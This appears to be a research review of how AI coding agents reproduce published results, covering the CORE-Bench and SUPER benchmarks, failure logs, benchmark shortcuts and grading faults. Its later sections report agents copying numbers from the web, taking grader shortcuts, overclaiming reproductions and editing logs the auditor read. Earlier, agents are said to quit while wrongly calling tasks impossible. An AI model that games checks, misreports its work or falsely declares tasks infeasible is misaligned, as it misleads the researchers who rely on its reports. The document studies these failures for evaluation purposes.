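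Using the same scaffold for every model doesn't guarantee a fair ranking either. The leaderboard team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected, so one scaffold could serve every model, but it dropped that assumption after the Opus 4.5 results. Its December statement argued that companies have a lasting advantage in building scaffolds because they can train their models to work well in their own. It also asked companies to name the scaffold whenever they publish a score. The GPT-5.1 result is a reason to give the version number as well.

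Near the top of the scale, differences between scores mean very little. On the corrected tasks, one agent solved all 39 and five others missed one. Nadgir and colleagues call two scores indistinguishable if the difference between them is smaller than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_k(1-s_k)}{n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $s_1$ is the best score, $s_k$ is the score it is compared with, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of tasks. They set $n_{\text{eff}}$ to the square root of 39, or about six, which makes the test very forgiving. For scores of 100% and 97.4%, the threshold is 12.4 points. Using all 39 tasks lowers it to about five points, still more than the actual difference of 2.6. By either standard, CORE-Bench can no longer show which of these agents is best at reproducing papers.

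## Where agents fail: evidence from their logs

An agent's log records each command and its output, so a reader can look for where a failed attempt went wrong. In the 2024 logs, agents were fairly good at handling faults that produced an error message, but many attempts to reproduce whole papers ended during installation. By 2026, the best agents on CORE-Bench usually got through installation, and their most common failure was reporting the wrong number.

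### Faults with and without an error message

Each of the 152 masked sub-problems in *SUPER* isolates one difficulty, so Bogin and colleagues can split the scores by type. They don't name the agent that earned these scores, but the implied overall score fits only two of the agents they tested, both with GPT-4o: SWE-Agent, and ReAct-SUPER with retries.

| Difficulty | Accuracy | Sub-problems | Average lines in the expert's solution |
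|---|---|---|---|
| Running GPU code on a CPU | 73% | 11 | 5.1 |
| Exceptions and bugs | 61% | 14 | 5.8 |
| Dependencies | 54% | 30 | 4.1 |
| Reaching the goal and reporting it | 43% | 38 | 6.5 |
| Configuration | 38% | 19 | 8.2 |
| Data | 27% | 36 | 22.7 |

When a script calls the GPU on a machine without one, Python stops and prints the line that failed, so the agent can delete the call and try again. But to make a script load only the first ten examples of a new dataset, an agent has to find and read the loading code without an error message to guide it. Agents commonly skipped this step. They invented arguments such as `n_examples=10` for scripts that didn't accept them. Sometimes they missed an argument that did exist and tried unsuccessfully to change the setting inside the files. Once an agent had chosen an approach, it didn't reconsider until the approach failed.

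Bogin and colleagues conclude that agents are better at problems with a specific error message than at open-ended ones. The table fits that conclusion, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that agents do better when the solution is shorter. Apart from dependencies, the longer the solutions to a type of problem, the lower the agents' accuracy. The data problems may have been hard because they needed exploration, because they needed 23 lines of code, or both.

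Even a clear error message may not show an agent how to fix the problem. In the log that Siegel and colleagues published for the CORE-Bench capsule that needed version 0.6 of `network-diffusion`, a clear error first appeared at step 10. The agent searched the package's files, reread the script and tried one of the authors' notebooks instead. At step 60, it tried to open a `requirements.txt` that it had found missing at step 4. At step 69, it wrote the file itself and requested the newest code from the package's repository, although it needed a release from years earlier. At step 72, it ran the script and got the same error.

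Loops like this one often used up the budget at the Hard level. Agents also got stuck on steps other than installation. In one log, GPT-4o mini opened the same file, `grapher.py`, four times in a row. Each time it gave much the same reason, that it needed to correct the import statements, but it made no edits in between.

### Fifty-six failures in 2026

In their scaffold comparison, Nadgir and colleagues tested ten combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning setting on the 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1. Of the 390 runs, 56 failed. The team used GPT-5.5 to read the logs and assign each failure a root cause.

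| Cause | Codex CLI (78 runs) | Claude Code (78 runs) | OpenCode (117 runs) | CORE-Agent (117 runs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric or computation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Repeated failed fixes until timeout | 0 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Dependency failure | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading an image or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
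| Slow-running process until timeout | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All failures | 3 | 7 | 20 | 26 | 56 |

The causes of failure differ sharply by scaffold. In CORE-Agent, 21 of the 26 failures were wrong values, rounding errors or answers from a fallback. OpenCode had none of these, and at least 14 of its 20 failures left no answer because the run timed out or the agent gave up. A missing answer is less dangerous for a user than a wrong one because the user can see that something failed.

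Some of this contrast comes from the test conditions. CORE-Agent had five hours per task and OpenCode had 45 minutes, so a run that would have timed out in OpenCode could continue in CORE-Agent and end with a wrong value. GPT-5.4 also accounts for 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures and Opus 4.6 for none, so the CORE-Agent column mostly describes one model. Timeouts were about as frequent in Claude Code (5 of 78 runs) as in OpenCode (9 of 117), but OpenCode also had runs that failed because the agent gave up or because of dependency problems, and Claude Code had none.

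Many of CORE-Agent's wrong answers came from reading figures after an earlier step had failed. When an agent read the answer from an image, it was right 93% of the time if it had run the code cleanly, but only 47% of the time if it had abandoned the original code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to such fallbacks.

### What has changed since 2024

Setup now causes far fewer agent failures. In 2024, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o scored 36 points lower when it had to build the environment and find the command itself. In the 2026 comparison, 14% of runs failed, counting failures of every kind. The tasks are not identical, and the team had removed the faulty ones, but these changes are too small to explain the difference.

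Installation is still a problem. Dependency failures and repeated failed fixes together make up 20 of the 56 cases in the table, and many of the failed fixes concerned packages. In one task about the sharing of political news, Opus 4.6 in OpenCode spent its time trying to compile a component of `bsts`, an R package that wasn't needed for the figure it had to reproduce. In Claude Code, the same model first traced which scripts produced the figure, ran those, and never reached the code that used `bsts`.

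A failure caused by a package problem can also be labeled as something else. An agent that can't install a package may write a simplified calculation instead and report its result, which looks like a wrong computation. Nobody can say whether the share of wrong metrics has grown, because Siegel and colleagues described common failures in 2024 without counting them.

Setup obstacles are still frequent even where they no longer stop the agent. Nadgir and colleagues also searched the logs of 25 sessions in which GPT-5.4, with a person available to help, reproduced results from published papers outside the benchmark. They found 122 obstacles, 74 of them during setup, 40 while the code was running and eight while the agent was extracting or reporting results. By another count in the same paper, the agent at least partly resolved 112 of 114 obstacles.

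### Other logs from research code

The most common cause of failure depends on where a test ends. In *HerAgent* (2026), which covers general software projects, incomplete dependencies account for 45.6% of the classified failures and dependency conflicts for another 17.5%. Its tests end once the environment works, so later errors, such as reporting the wrong metric, can't occur.

*DeployBench* (2026) is closer to research practice because its agents have to deploy the software that accompanies papers. Its evaluator first runs a general check of the environment and then a check written for the particular task. The general check caught 45.3% of 181 failed runs. The other 54.7% failed only the task-specific check, for example because an expected program, dataset or output was missing. The causes of failure include problems with packages and GPU drivers, components in other languages that wouldn't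 compile, and virtual machines that wouldn't start.

*ResearchEnvBench* (2026) reports that agents often installed the listed packages and could detect the GPU, but the repository's own training or inference command still failed. A minimal run on a CPU worked in only 51.7% to 58.6% of the repositories where it applied. The missing dependency was often an extension that had to be compiled to match the installed versions of PyTorch and CUDA, or a second framework that the agent hadn't expected. It was rarely a major library such as PyTorch.

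In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents have to reproduce claims from machine learning papers. Depending on the task, they can run released code, must retrain, or must rebuild the method without code. The most common process failure, in 63 of 400 runs, was reimplementing something without checking the result. Thirty-eight of these runs were in the tasks without code. The other 25 were in tasks with released code, so agents sometimes rebuilt a method when they could have started from the original.

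Agents also stop too soon. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test on astrophysics papers, they often submitted early and wrongly claimed that the task was impossible or needed too much computing power. The problem was most prominent with o3 and o4-mini, both now old, but the seven runs on CORE-Bench v1.1 that ended without an answer suggest that it hasn't disappeared.

All these categories depend on someone's judgement of the log. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) compared its automatic evaluator with human experts and found only moderate agreement on detailed failure labels. Its most common labels were incomplete procedures and departures from the paper's method, which are easy to confuse when an agent skips a step. Nadgir and colleagues don't report a similar comparison for the 56 failures, so small differences between their category counts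 mean little.

### A path that was too long

In one CORE-Bench task, the agent must report a PyTorch classifier's AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the model separates two classes. The science is straightforward, but the code crashed in several runs for a reason unrelated to the paper.

PyTorch's data loader crashed because the test system had put the agent's files in a deeply nested folder. The loader can start extra processes, called workers, to prepare data while the model is busy, and the paper's script starts 16. The workers communicate through sockets, channels between programs on the same machine, whose addresses are file paths. Linux limits these paths to 108 bytes, and the nested folder made the path too long.

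GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI solved the problem as follows:

1. It ran the authors' demo script, which crashed in the data loader.
2. It traced the crash to the length of the socket path.
3. It changed `num_workers` from 16 to 0, so that the main process loaded the data itself and needed no sockets.
4. It ran the script again to the end and reported the correct AUC.

The change slows loading but does not alter the model or the data. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 made the same diagnosis and the same edit.

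In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 never reached the crash. The input folder was empty because its links to the data pointed to a directory that didn't exist. The agent could have repaired the links, but it searched the web for the paper's results and submitted an AUC from a different experimental condition. Opus 4.6 also found broken links in CORE-Agent, but it replaced them with correct ones and then set `num_workers` to 0 before the crash had occurred.

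Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, also made the right repair and computed the correct AUC, but the 45-minute limit ran out before the system collected its answer. The run counts as a failure, as does the one in which GPT-5.4 copied a number from the web. In OpenCode, Opus 4.6 finished the task in 35 messages, about half as many as in Claude Code.

The long path and the broken links didn't come from the researchers' repository, and someone who downloaded the code into an ordinary folder would probably not have encountered them. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent also encountered broken links in at least one other task, which asked for the study group with the highest median on a heart measurement. The model overlooked a script one folder deeper, took a group name from an unrelated notebook and stopped after eight messages. Nadgir and colleagues don't report how many of its 19 failures began with broken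 links. If many did, those failures show how the model handles a faulty workspace rather than how it handles research code.

### A chain of R packages

In a second task, the agent has to run a method for grouping drugs, written in R, and report the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises how well the method finds the right pairs of drugs without including wrong ones. The code relies on Bioconductor, a collection of R packages for biology. Each Bioconductor release is meant for a particular version of R, so running old code on a new version can cause a series of conflicts.

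| Agent | Difficulty | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | A required package wouldn't install | Wrote a small substitute and ran the full pipeline | Correct |
| Opus 4.5, OpenCode | Bioconductor version conflicts | Resolved them one by one and ran the full pipeline | Correct |
| Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent | `rJava` wouldn't load | Used a simplified calculation without the preprocessing | Wrong |
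| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | `curl` wouldn't compile | Rewrote the pipeline with different preprocessing | Wrong |
| GPT-5.4, CORE-Agent | Four AUC values to choose from | Reported the wrong one | Wrong |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI, high effort | Several AUC values to choose from | Reported the wrong one | Wrong |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI, medium effort | Not reported | Skipped the preprocessing | Wrong |

GPT-5.4's solution in OpenCode is the most inventive. Installing the blocked package properly would have meant resolving its many dependencies, but the pipeline needed it only for one class, a definition of how a saved data object is organised. The agent wrote a local package containing just that class, which was enough to load the data. It then fixed the original code where it broke under R 4, ran the full pipeline and took the value from the output.

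In OpenCode, Opus 4.5 took the slower approach of repairing the original pipeline. It resolved the version conflicts, downgraded the `BH` package, fixed the same kind of R 4 errors and ran everything, which took 195 messages. In the other two scaffolds, it abandoned the original pipeline after it couldn't get one package to work. In Claude Code, the obstacle was missing development files for a system library that was already installed. These files are usually available as a separate package, so installing them would probably have taken much less work than rewriting the pipeline.

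The runs that reported the wrong AUC had a different problem. The code produces one AUC for the drug-sensitivity data and another for the integrated data, and the correct answer is the integrated one. But the question describes this value as the "overall AUC" from a curve "generated with the CTRPv2 sensitivity dataset", so an agent could easily misread it and report the sensitivity value.

This single task produced five of the 56 failures, including two of Codex CLI's three. The 56 failures are therefore not independent, and one awkward task can noticeably change the shares.

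### Repairing the code or rewriting it

The drug task fits a broader pattern in the logs. Agents succeeded in 95.2% of the 269 runs where they diagnosed a fault and made a targeted fix, compared with 67.8% of the 59 runs where they abandoned the original implementation and wrote their own. Codex CLI used targeted fixes 82% of the time, and CORE-Agent used them 49% of the time.

Agents may be more likely to rewrite code when the task is harder. If they repaired the easy repositories and rewrote the hopeless ones, rewriting would have a low success rate even if it did no harm. A low success rate is therefore not enough to show that agents should stop rewriting code.

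Research on software agents shows that this sort of correlation can be misleading when task difficulty isn't accounted for. Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones overall, but *Failure as a Process* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), which examined 9,374 runs, found that they tend to be shorter among tasks of similar difficulty.

Nadgir and colleagues made a similar check by looking only at the 26 capsules where some runs used a fix and others a rewrite. Fixes succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%, almost the same gap as before, so differences between tasks probably explain little of it. But each capsule has few runs, and if the team pooled them across capsules, the harder capsules could still have contributed more of the rewrites.

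A more serious objection is that two runs on the same capsule can face different difficulties. Opus 4.5 had a problem with `rJava` in one scaffold and with `curl` in another. Agents also tend to rewrite only after several repairs have failed, so those runs were already going badly before the rewrite. Models and scaffolds differ between runs too, and CORE-Agent, which repaired code least often, had broken links and other problems.

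Nadgir and colleagues only observed what agents chose to do, but an experiment could settle the question. Researchers could pause a run when the code fails, copy its state, and tell the agent to repair the code in one copy and rewrite it in the other. SUPER's masked tasks already start agents from a prepared state in this way.

Even if the whole gap were causal, raising the success rate of the 59 rewrites to that of the fixes would add only about 16 successes, lifting the overall rate from 86% to 90%.

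There is still good reason to think that rewriting does some harm, because code records choices that the paper and the README leave out, and an agent that discards the code has to guess them. In the drug task, Opus 4.5's rewrite used different preprocessing and so produced a different number. *RECLAIM* describes a safer way to work. When agents patched released code, they disclosed the patch and showed that it left the graded computation unchanged. When they had to rebuild a component, they checked it against a number in the paper before using computing time on it.

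### Steps that nobody wrote down

Some failures occur because researchers left necessary information out of their instructions, so the agent has to reconstruct it or guess. Such omissions are common in research code. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites one study in which only 25% of R files from the Harvard Dataverse archive ran at the first attempt, and another in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks didn't document their external dependencies.

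Many omissions are easy to repair because the code fails where the step is missing. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* lists several from the replication packages it tested. One script uses functions from the R package `dplyr` without loading it, presumably because the author already had it loaded. Another project fails because its `outputs/` folder is missing. An agent can fix each of these with one line of code. It can't fix a replication package that lacks the data file `Coding Stories 2.csv` unless the file is available elsewhere.

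The `network-diffusion` capsule is an intermediate case. The missing version number caused an error, but the error message didn't include the number. An agent could have looked up the package's releases and tried those from around the time of the paper, roughly as a person would.

Omissions that cause no error are worse. One question in the original CORE-Bench requires a value from a classifier's ROC curve. The original environment used Python 3.6. The script also runs with Python 3.12 and newer libraries, but it produces a different answer. An agent could therefore run the script correctly in a modern environment and still report a number that doesn't match.

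*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gives a detailed example from a study based on the International Social Survey Programme. Agents had to reconstruct the analysis without the authors' code. Four choices about the sample appear in neither the paper nor its supplement:

- what to do with the value 999,996, which stands for "no answer" in the 1996 data on household income
- how to fill in self-employment for people outside the labour force
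- how to convert the education codes, which differ between 1996 and 2006, into the paper's three categories
- which country to leave out as the reference in the statistical model

The answers to all four questions are in the paper's Stata file. Without it, agents made different but defensible choices, and the sample size varied by up to about 1,000 respondents between runs. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily do better, because the material it receives doesn't include this information.

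For seven papers in *RECLAIM*, the released configuration file or model description contradicts a setting given in the paper. An agent that carefully follows either source may get the wrong result, and it may have no way to tell which setting the authors used.

Attributing all of these failures to the agent is misleading. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) studies agents that reproduce social science results using a description of the methods, and tries to separate the causes of failure. When a number doesn't match, a language model compares the agent's code with the original and looks for the discrepancy. An auditing step then attributes the discrepancy to missing data, a paper that describes its code incorrectly or incompletely, a faulty summary of the methods, or an agent that didn't follow the summary. The first two count as human errors and the last two as errors of the automated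 system.

The main benchmarks leave out much of this difficulty, so their scores don't fully reflect it. SUPER's instructions specify the choices its experts had to make, and CORE-Bench's prompts describe which code to run. These details make the grading fair, because two competent agents should get the same answer. But agents will meet undocumented choices more often in ordinary repositories than in these benchmarks.

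## When a correct answer does not show a reproduction

CORE-Bench's grader compares an agent's answer with a reference answer and does not check how the agent got it. It can therefore fail an agent that did the work properly, or pass one that never ran the code. In a 2026 audit, Nadgir and colleagues found faults of this sort in 31 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard. Fifteen tasks contained an error. In 20, an agent could read the answer from files already in the folder, or trivially work it out from them. Four had both problems.

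A *shortcut* is a way to get the right answer without doing the work. Both errors and shortcuts reduce a benchmark's *construct validity*, how well its score measures the intended ability.

### What was wrong with the tasks

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the reference answer is the lowest |
| Unclear or mistaken question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset, but it's unclear which dataset |
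| Grading fault | 7 | A text file gives the full accuracy and a figure gives a rounded one, and the grader accepts only the rounded one |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The code needs a dataset from an address that no longer works |
| Shortcut | 20 | The agent can count rows in a data file |

Rounding caused trouble in one task, where Opus 4.6 computed an AUC of 0.4929241 in three different scaffolds but each time submitted 0.493, the rounded value from the figure's legend. The corrected grader accepts either number.

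The team's detailed examples come from CORE-Bench Hard and from an early version of a second task set, described below. To answer one question, an agent must give the label of the blue line in a plot. Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, assigns colours in a fixed order starting with blue, so the agent can read the first line's label from the plotting code without drawing the plot.

Another question asks how many methodological counter-arguments a group of researchers offered in defence of a study that others had failed to replicate. An agent can answer it with one command that counts the rows marked `TRUE` in the `methodsCounter` column of a data file. This isn't exactly cheating, since the count is correct, but it doesn't show whether the agent can set up and run the paper's code.

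Conversely, an agent can run the authors' script without a mistake and still fail the ROC-curve question mentioned earlier, because the answer changes between Python 3.6 and Python 3.12.

Some results also varied when the team had thought they were fixed. One task asks which line in a plot is highest at the tenth iteration. The code gave the same answer in all three runs when the team built the task. Later, several agents failed it without any visible mistake, so the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. Three runs are a weak test for this. If the code gives a different answer one time in five, all three runs will still agree with probability

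$$0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.52.$$

### How the audit worked

Nadgir and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches agents' logs for behaviour described in a written rubric. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did the searching. The rubrics asked three questions:

- If the grader failed the attempt, did the agent in fact solve the task and give a defensible answer?
- If the grader passed it, did the agent skip the reproduction or do the wrong final calculation?
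- In either case, could an agent get the answer directly from existing files, or with a trivial operation such as filtering and counting?

The researchers then read the logs of every task that the agent had failed or the model had flagged. They judged the agent's process separately from its final calculation. If an agent had done both correctly and still failed, they corrected the question or the grading. They treated a task as invalid when an agent had passed by guessing or using an old result. In total, they removed 16 tasks and edited 15, sometimes by dropping only the affected question.

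The count of 20 shortcuts may be too low, because nobody had to read successful attempts that the model hadn't flagged. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that log analysis isn't exhaustive and that some faults show up only in particular runs. They plan to keep updating the tasks.

The figure of 20 also counts tasks in which a shortcut existed, not times agents took one, so it doesn't show that 20 of the 45 answers in a high-scoring run were fake. The later scores suggest that shortcuts contributed fairly little. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 95.5% on the original tasks after the manual regrading and 89.7% on the corrected ones. If it had depended heavily on shortcuts, closing them should have lowered its score much more.

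### Why the faults went unnoticed

The benchmark's developers had checked every paper by hand, but the faults still went unnoticed for more than a year. Nadgir and colleagues say this is because the agents of 2024 were too weak to expose them. Those agents often got stuck on version conflicts, so they rarely produced a correct answer that a grader could wrongly reject.

This is convincing for the errors. When an agent fails 35 of 45 tasks, a few wrongly graded answers are hard to notice among the real failures. Opus 4.5 failed only ten under the automatic grading, few enough for people to read one by one, and most of those failures turned out to come from errors in the benchmark.

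This argument is less convincing for the shortcuts, because counting rows in a file doesn't require a working installation. GPT-4o could have taken some of these shortcuts in 2024. Siegel and colleagues improved their agent mostly by reading failed attempts, which wouldn't include successful shortcuts. The agent may therefore also have produced some of the correct answers behind the 21.5% score from 2024 without reproducing the results.

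### The corrected tasks and a test in other fields

The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 13 computer science tasks, 10 social science tasks and 16 medical tasks. The original had 18 computer science tasks, so the new version is a slightly less direct test of machine learning code.

The grader now allows for tiny numerical differences at the edges of the accepted range, and it accepts an unrounded result where the reference is rounded. For a few questions, it accepts more than one answer. In one case, the paper's code prints three p-values that could each fit the question, and all three now pass. This is fair to the agent, but a pass no longer shows which of the three calculations the agent meant to report.

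A second set, CORE-Bench OOD, tests whether agents do as well in other fields. OOD stands for "out of distribution" because the tasks differ from those in the original benchmark. Ten of the 19 tasks are from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. The team ran it only with OpenAI models in Codex CLI. The table gives the scores for the standard configurations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

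| Model and reasoning effort | v1.1 (39 tasks) | OOD (19 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 84.6% (70.3–92.8) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 87.2% (73.3–94.4) | 94.7% (75.4–99.1) |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 94.9% (83.1–98.6) | 100% (83.2–100) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
| GPT-5.4, low | 92.3% (79.7–97.3) | 84.2% (62.4–94.5) |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 94.9% (83.1–98.6) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
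| GPT-5.4, high | 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 100% (83.2–100) |

The intervals treat the tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. They use Wilson's method, which gives a sensible range even for a perfect score. When an agent solves all $n$ tasks, the lower end of the interval is

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}.$$

If an agent solves every task, the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is 83.2% with 19 tasks and 91.0% with 39. The agent would have to solve 73 out of 73 to raise the lower end to 95%. An agent with a perfect score on the 19 tasks in CORE-Bench OOD could therefore still fail about one similar task in six.

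With four more configurations included, each using a different number of subagents, the average score was 94.0% on v1.1 and 90.8% on OOD. This is good evidence that the agents' ability isn't confined to the original three fields. It doesn't rule out a drop of ten points or more, because all the OOD scores come from the same 19 tasks.

Using the forgiving test described earlier, Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the top five agents on OOD are statistically indistinguishable. With 19 tasks, an agent that solved 11 would be indistinguishable under that test from one that solved all 19. The result is poor evidence that the five agents are equally good, because the set can do little to separate them.

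How the team built OOD may also have raised the scores. It had 24 tasks after a first round of corrections. The researchers then examined the tasks that agents had failed in 12 Codex CLI runs and removed five as faulty. If the reported results come from those runs, as seems likely, each of the five had counted against at least one agent. The removals may all have been justified, but a check limited to failures won't find tasks that are too easy to pass.

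### Which repairs are legitimate

Almost every old repository needs some change before it runs, so a rule against all edits would make most of them impossible to reproduce. Nadgir and colleagues wrote a workable rule for agents in a separate study with people. The agent had to get the result by running the paper's code and could not change any script's "scientific logic". It could change package versions, paths, outdated function calls, configuration variables and runtime arguments.

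Correcting a path clearly fits this rule. So does setting `num_workers` to 0 in the PyTorch task described earlier.

Runtime arguments are harder to classify. An agent that runs out of GPU memory may halve the batch size to fit the machine, but as *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) points out, this can also alter how training proceeds, including the effective learning-rate schedule. The paper proposes that researchers declare in advance which changes a study permits, because the name of a setting isn't enough to classify a change to it.

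Replacing a package with a small substitute, or *stub*, can be legitimate too. The stub that GPT-5.4 wrote in the drug-grouping task supplied a data format and did no calculations, so it was unlikely to change the answer. A stub for a package that does some of the statistics could more easily change it.

Two cases in *RECLAIM* show when a run that replaces code still counts as a reproduction. On one paper, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rebuilt a failing package from source. When the original scoring program then ran out of memory, the agent rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. On another paper, the same model replaced a package with its own port and didn't validate it, and the auditor disqualified the run. Both runs replaced someone else's code, but only the first had evidence that the replacement behaved the same way.

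Running only part of the pipeline is often sensible. In the political-news task, Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent copied the relevant script, commented out the packages it couldn't install, ran only what the figure needed, and got the right answer. The audit accepted attempts like this if the final calculation was correct. A pass on the corrected benchmark therefore shows that the agent reproduced one result, but the rest of the paper's code may not run.

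A partial run can also change the answer without warning. One task requires a p-value from a bootstrap, a method that draws repeated random samples from the data. The original script sets the random seed at the start, which makes the draws repeatable. An agent that runs only the bootstrap section never sets the seed, so its samples differ from the original ones and vary from run to run.

An agent that reports a number it found elsewhere has not reproduced the result, even if the number is correct. Every agent in the scaffold comparison had full access to the web. If, in the PyTorch task, GPT-5.4 had copied the right AUC from the web, it would have passed the automatic grader without training or running anything.

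### When the reader sees only the number

Someone who asks an agent to reproduce a result usually wants to know whether the code works and supports the paper. If the agent discloses that it replaced a package, the reader can judge whether the replacement matters. Without that disclosure, a matching number looks like evidence about code that may never have run. A mismatch is just as misleading, because the reader may blame the paper for a difference the agent introduced.

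Repeated attempts can mislead in the same way. If an agent trains a model five times and reports only the run closest to the published accuracy, every run may be genuine, but the reader still needs to know about the other four. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* argues that reviewers who see only the final output may miss this selection, and suggests fixing the number of attempts in advance and recording every one. It didn't test whether agents actually develop such habits.

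The closest measurement for reproduction is in *RECLAIM*, where agents end each run with a report in which they list any changes and state whether they reproduced the result. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits the run by tracing each reported number to the command that produced it. Across 400 attempts by four models, the agents claimed 128 reproductions and the auditor confirmed 73 of them.

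The gap understates the number of false claims, because agents also failed to claim some results they had reproduced. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, and the auditor confirmed ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, and the auditor confirmed 27. Based on these counts, the auditor did not confirm at least 63 of the 128 claims, or about half.

Few of those claims necessarily involved deliberate deception. In nine of the 400 runs, the agent mainly repeated a number that came with the authors' release. In another 38, it measured the wrong released artifact, which could easily be an honest mistake. Other runs missed the required accuracy. A reader without access to the logs could mistake any of these for a successful reproduction.

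The auditor's verdicts on whether a run had reproduced the result agreed with human graders' at an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agents could also edit the logs that the auditor read, and the researchers had no check for this. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the rate of one false claim in two may not apply to the strongest agents of 2026.

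Research on agents that write their own papers suggests where wrong numbers come from. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers that nine agents had written on 15 open research problems. Only 21 had passed an integrity check by a language model. The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run than the paper stated.

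An automatic check that searches the agent's output for the reported value would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. The low pass rate is less certain, because when Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a different judge, twice as many passed.

There is also evidence of agents reporting their work honestly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which the researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents dropped attractive claims in favour of negative results. Subagents invented or misstated a result in five cases, but the main agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. Two projects are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that an explicit instruction to check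 results is worth including.

Neither study of open-ended research measures reproduction directly. An agent reproducing a paper has a published number to aim at, which adds a temptation to cheat that is absent in original research. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) counts both copying a metric from the target paper and inventing one as fabrication.

*ReproBridge* (2026) addresses this problem by making a person responsible for checking how the number was computed. Agents may help with setup and debugging, but a human verifier has to inspect the scripts that actually ran, including the agent's edits, the data loading, the choice of saved model and the extraction of the metric. The agent's summary, an error-free run and a number close to the published one are not enough on their own. This inspection takes time, which reduces the labour saved by using an agent.

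### What the benchmarks leave out

Even if agents honestly and completely reproduced every task, the results would show only what they can do on the tasks the designers chose. The designers limited the tasks for practical reasons, but each limit removes something that a person reproducing papers would encounter.

| Limit | Designers' reason | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench: code runs locally | The task must have a known answer | Papers whose code no longer works |
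| CORE-Bench: under 45 minutes and 10 GB | The team had limited time and hardware | Long training runs and large datasets |
| CORE-Bench: a simple command starts the code | The prompt can describe it in words | Pipelines with many manual steps |
| CORE-Bench: clearly labelled output with little variation | The team can write clear questions and verify the answers | Disorganised or unstable results |
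| SUPER: no GPU and at most ten minutes of computing | Tests are faster and cheaper | GPU conflicts, memory limits and full-scale training |
| SUPER: no change of Python version | The expert's solution must run in the team's notebook environment | Code that needs an older or newer Python |

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that many real papers don't meet their criteria. They wanted a high score to be attainable, and they compare their approach to SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench limited to tasks that people had confirmed as solvable. Because of this filtering, a failure is evidence about the agent's ability. With an unfiltered set of papers, someone would have to attempt each reproduction by hand to tell a weak agent from a broken repository.

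*RECLAIM* also criticises benchmarks that keep only papers with working code, and its survey gives an idea of how many papers this excludes. Of 687 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, 33% had released code, data and trained models, 44% had released code but no trained models, and 13% had no code. These categories cover only whether the files are available, so some of the released code may not run.

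The limits in SUPER are more debatable. *SUPER* states that these limits don't make the tasks easier and often make them harder, since an agent has to find where the code loads its data or adapt a GPU program to a CPU. This is partly right, since problems with data were the hardest type in SUPER. But running GPU code on a CPU was the easiest type, and it spares the agent the harder job of matching PyTorch, CUDA and compiled extensions to a particular GPU.

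The rule on Python versions excludes one of the most useful repairs for old code, changing the version, which the LinkBERT example needed. No full task in SUPER tests whether an agent would recognise the need for this change.

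## Reproduction outside the benchmarks

In 2026, several groups tried using agents to reproduce papers whose code, unlike the benchmarks' pre-tested tasks, might not work at all. Some had a person operating the agent, while others ran agents on papers from across a whole conference.

### A randomized study with people

Nadgir and colleagues measured how much time an agent saves. Five evaluators, all with a master's degree in data science and experience reproducing results, worked on 20 papers. Ten were machine learning papers that had won awards at major conferences since 2011. The other ten were social science papers that the Institute for Replication, an organisation that rechecks published studies, had already examined. The team picked one published result from each paper to reproduce.

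Each evaluator attempted ten papers in random order, five with an agent and five without, for a total of 50 sessions across all evaluators. Two or three evaluators attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without. No evaluator worked on a paper they had seen while the team was choosing the set.

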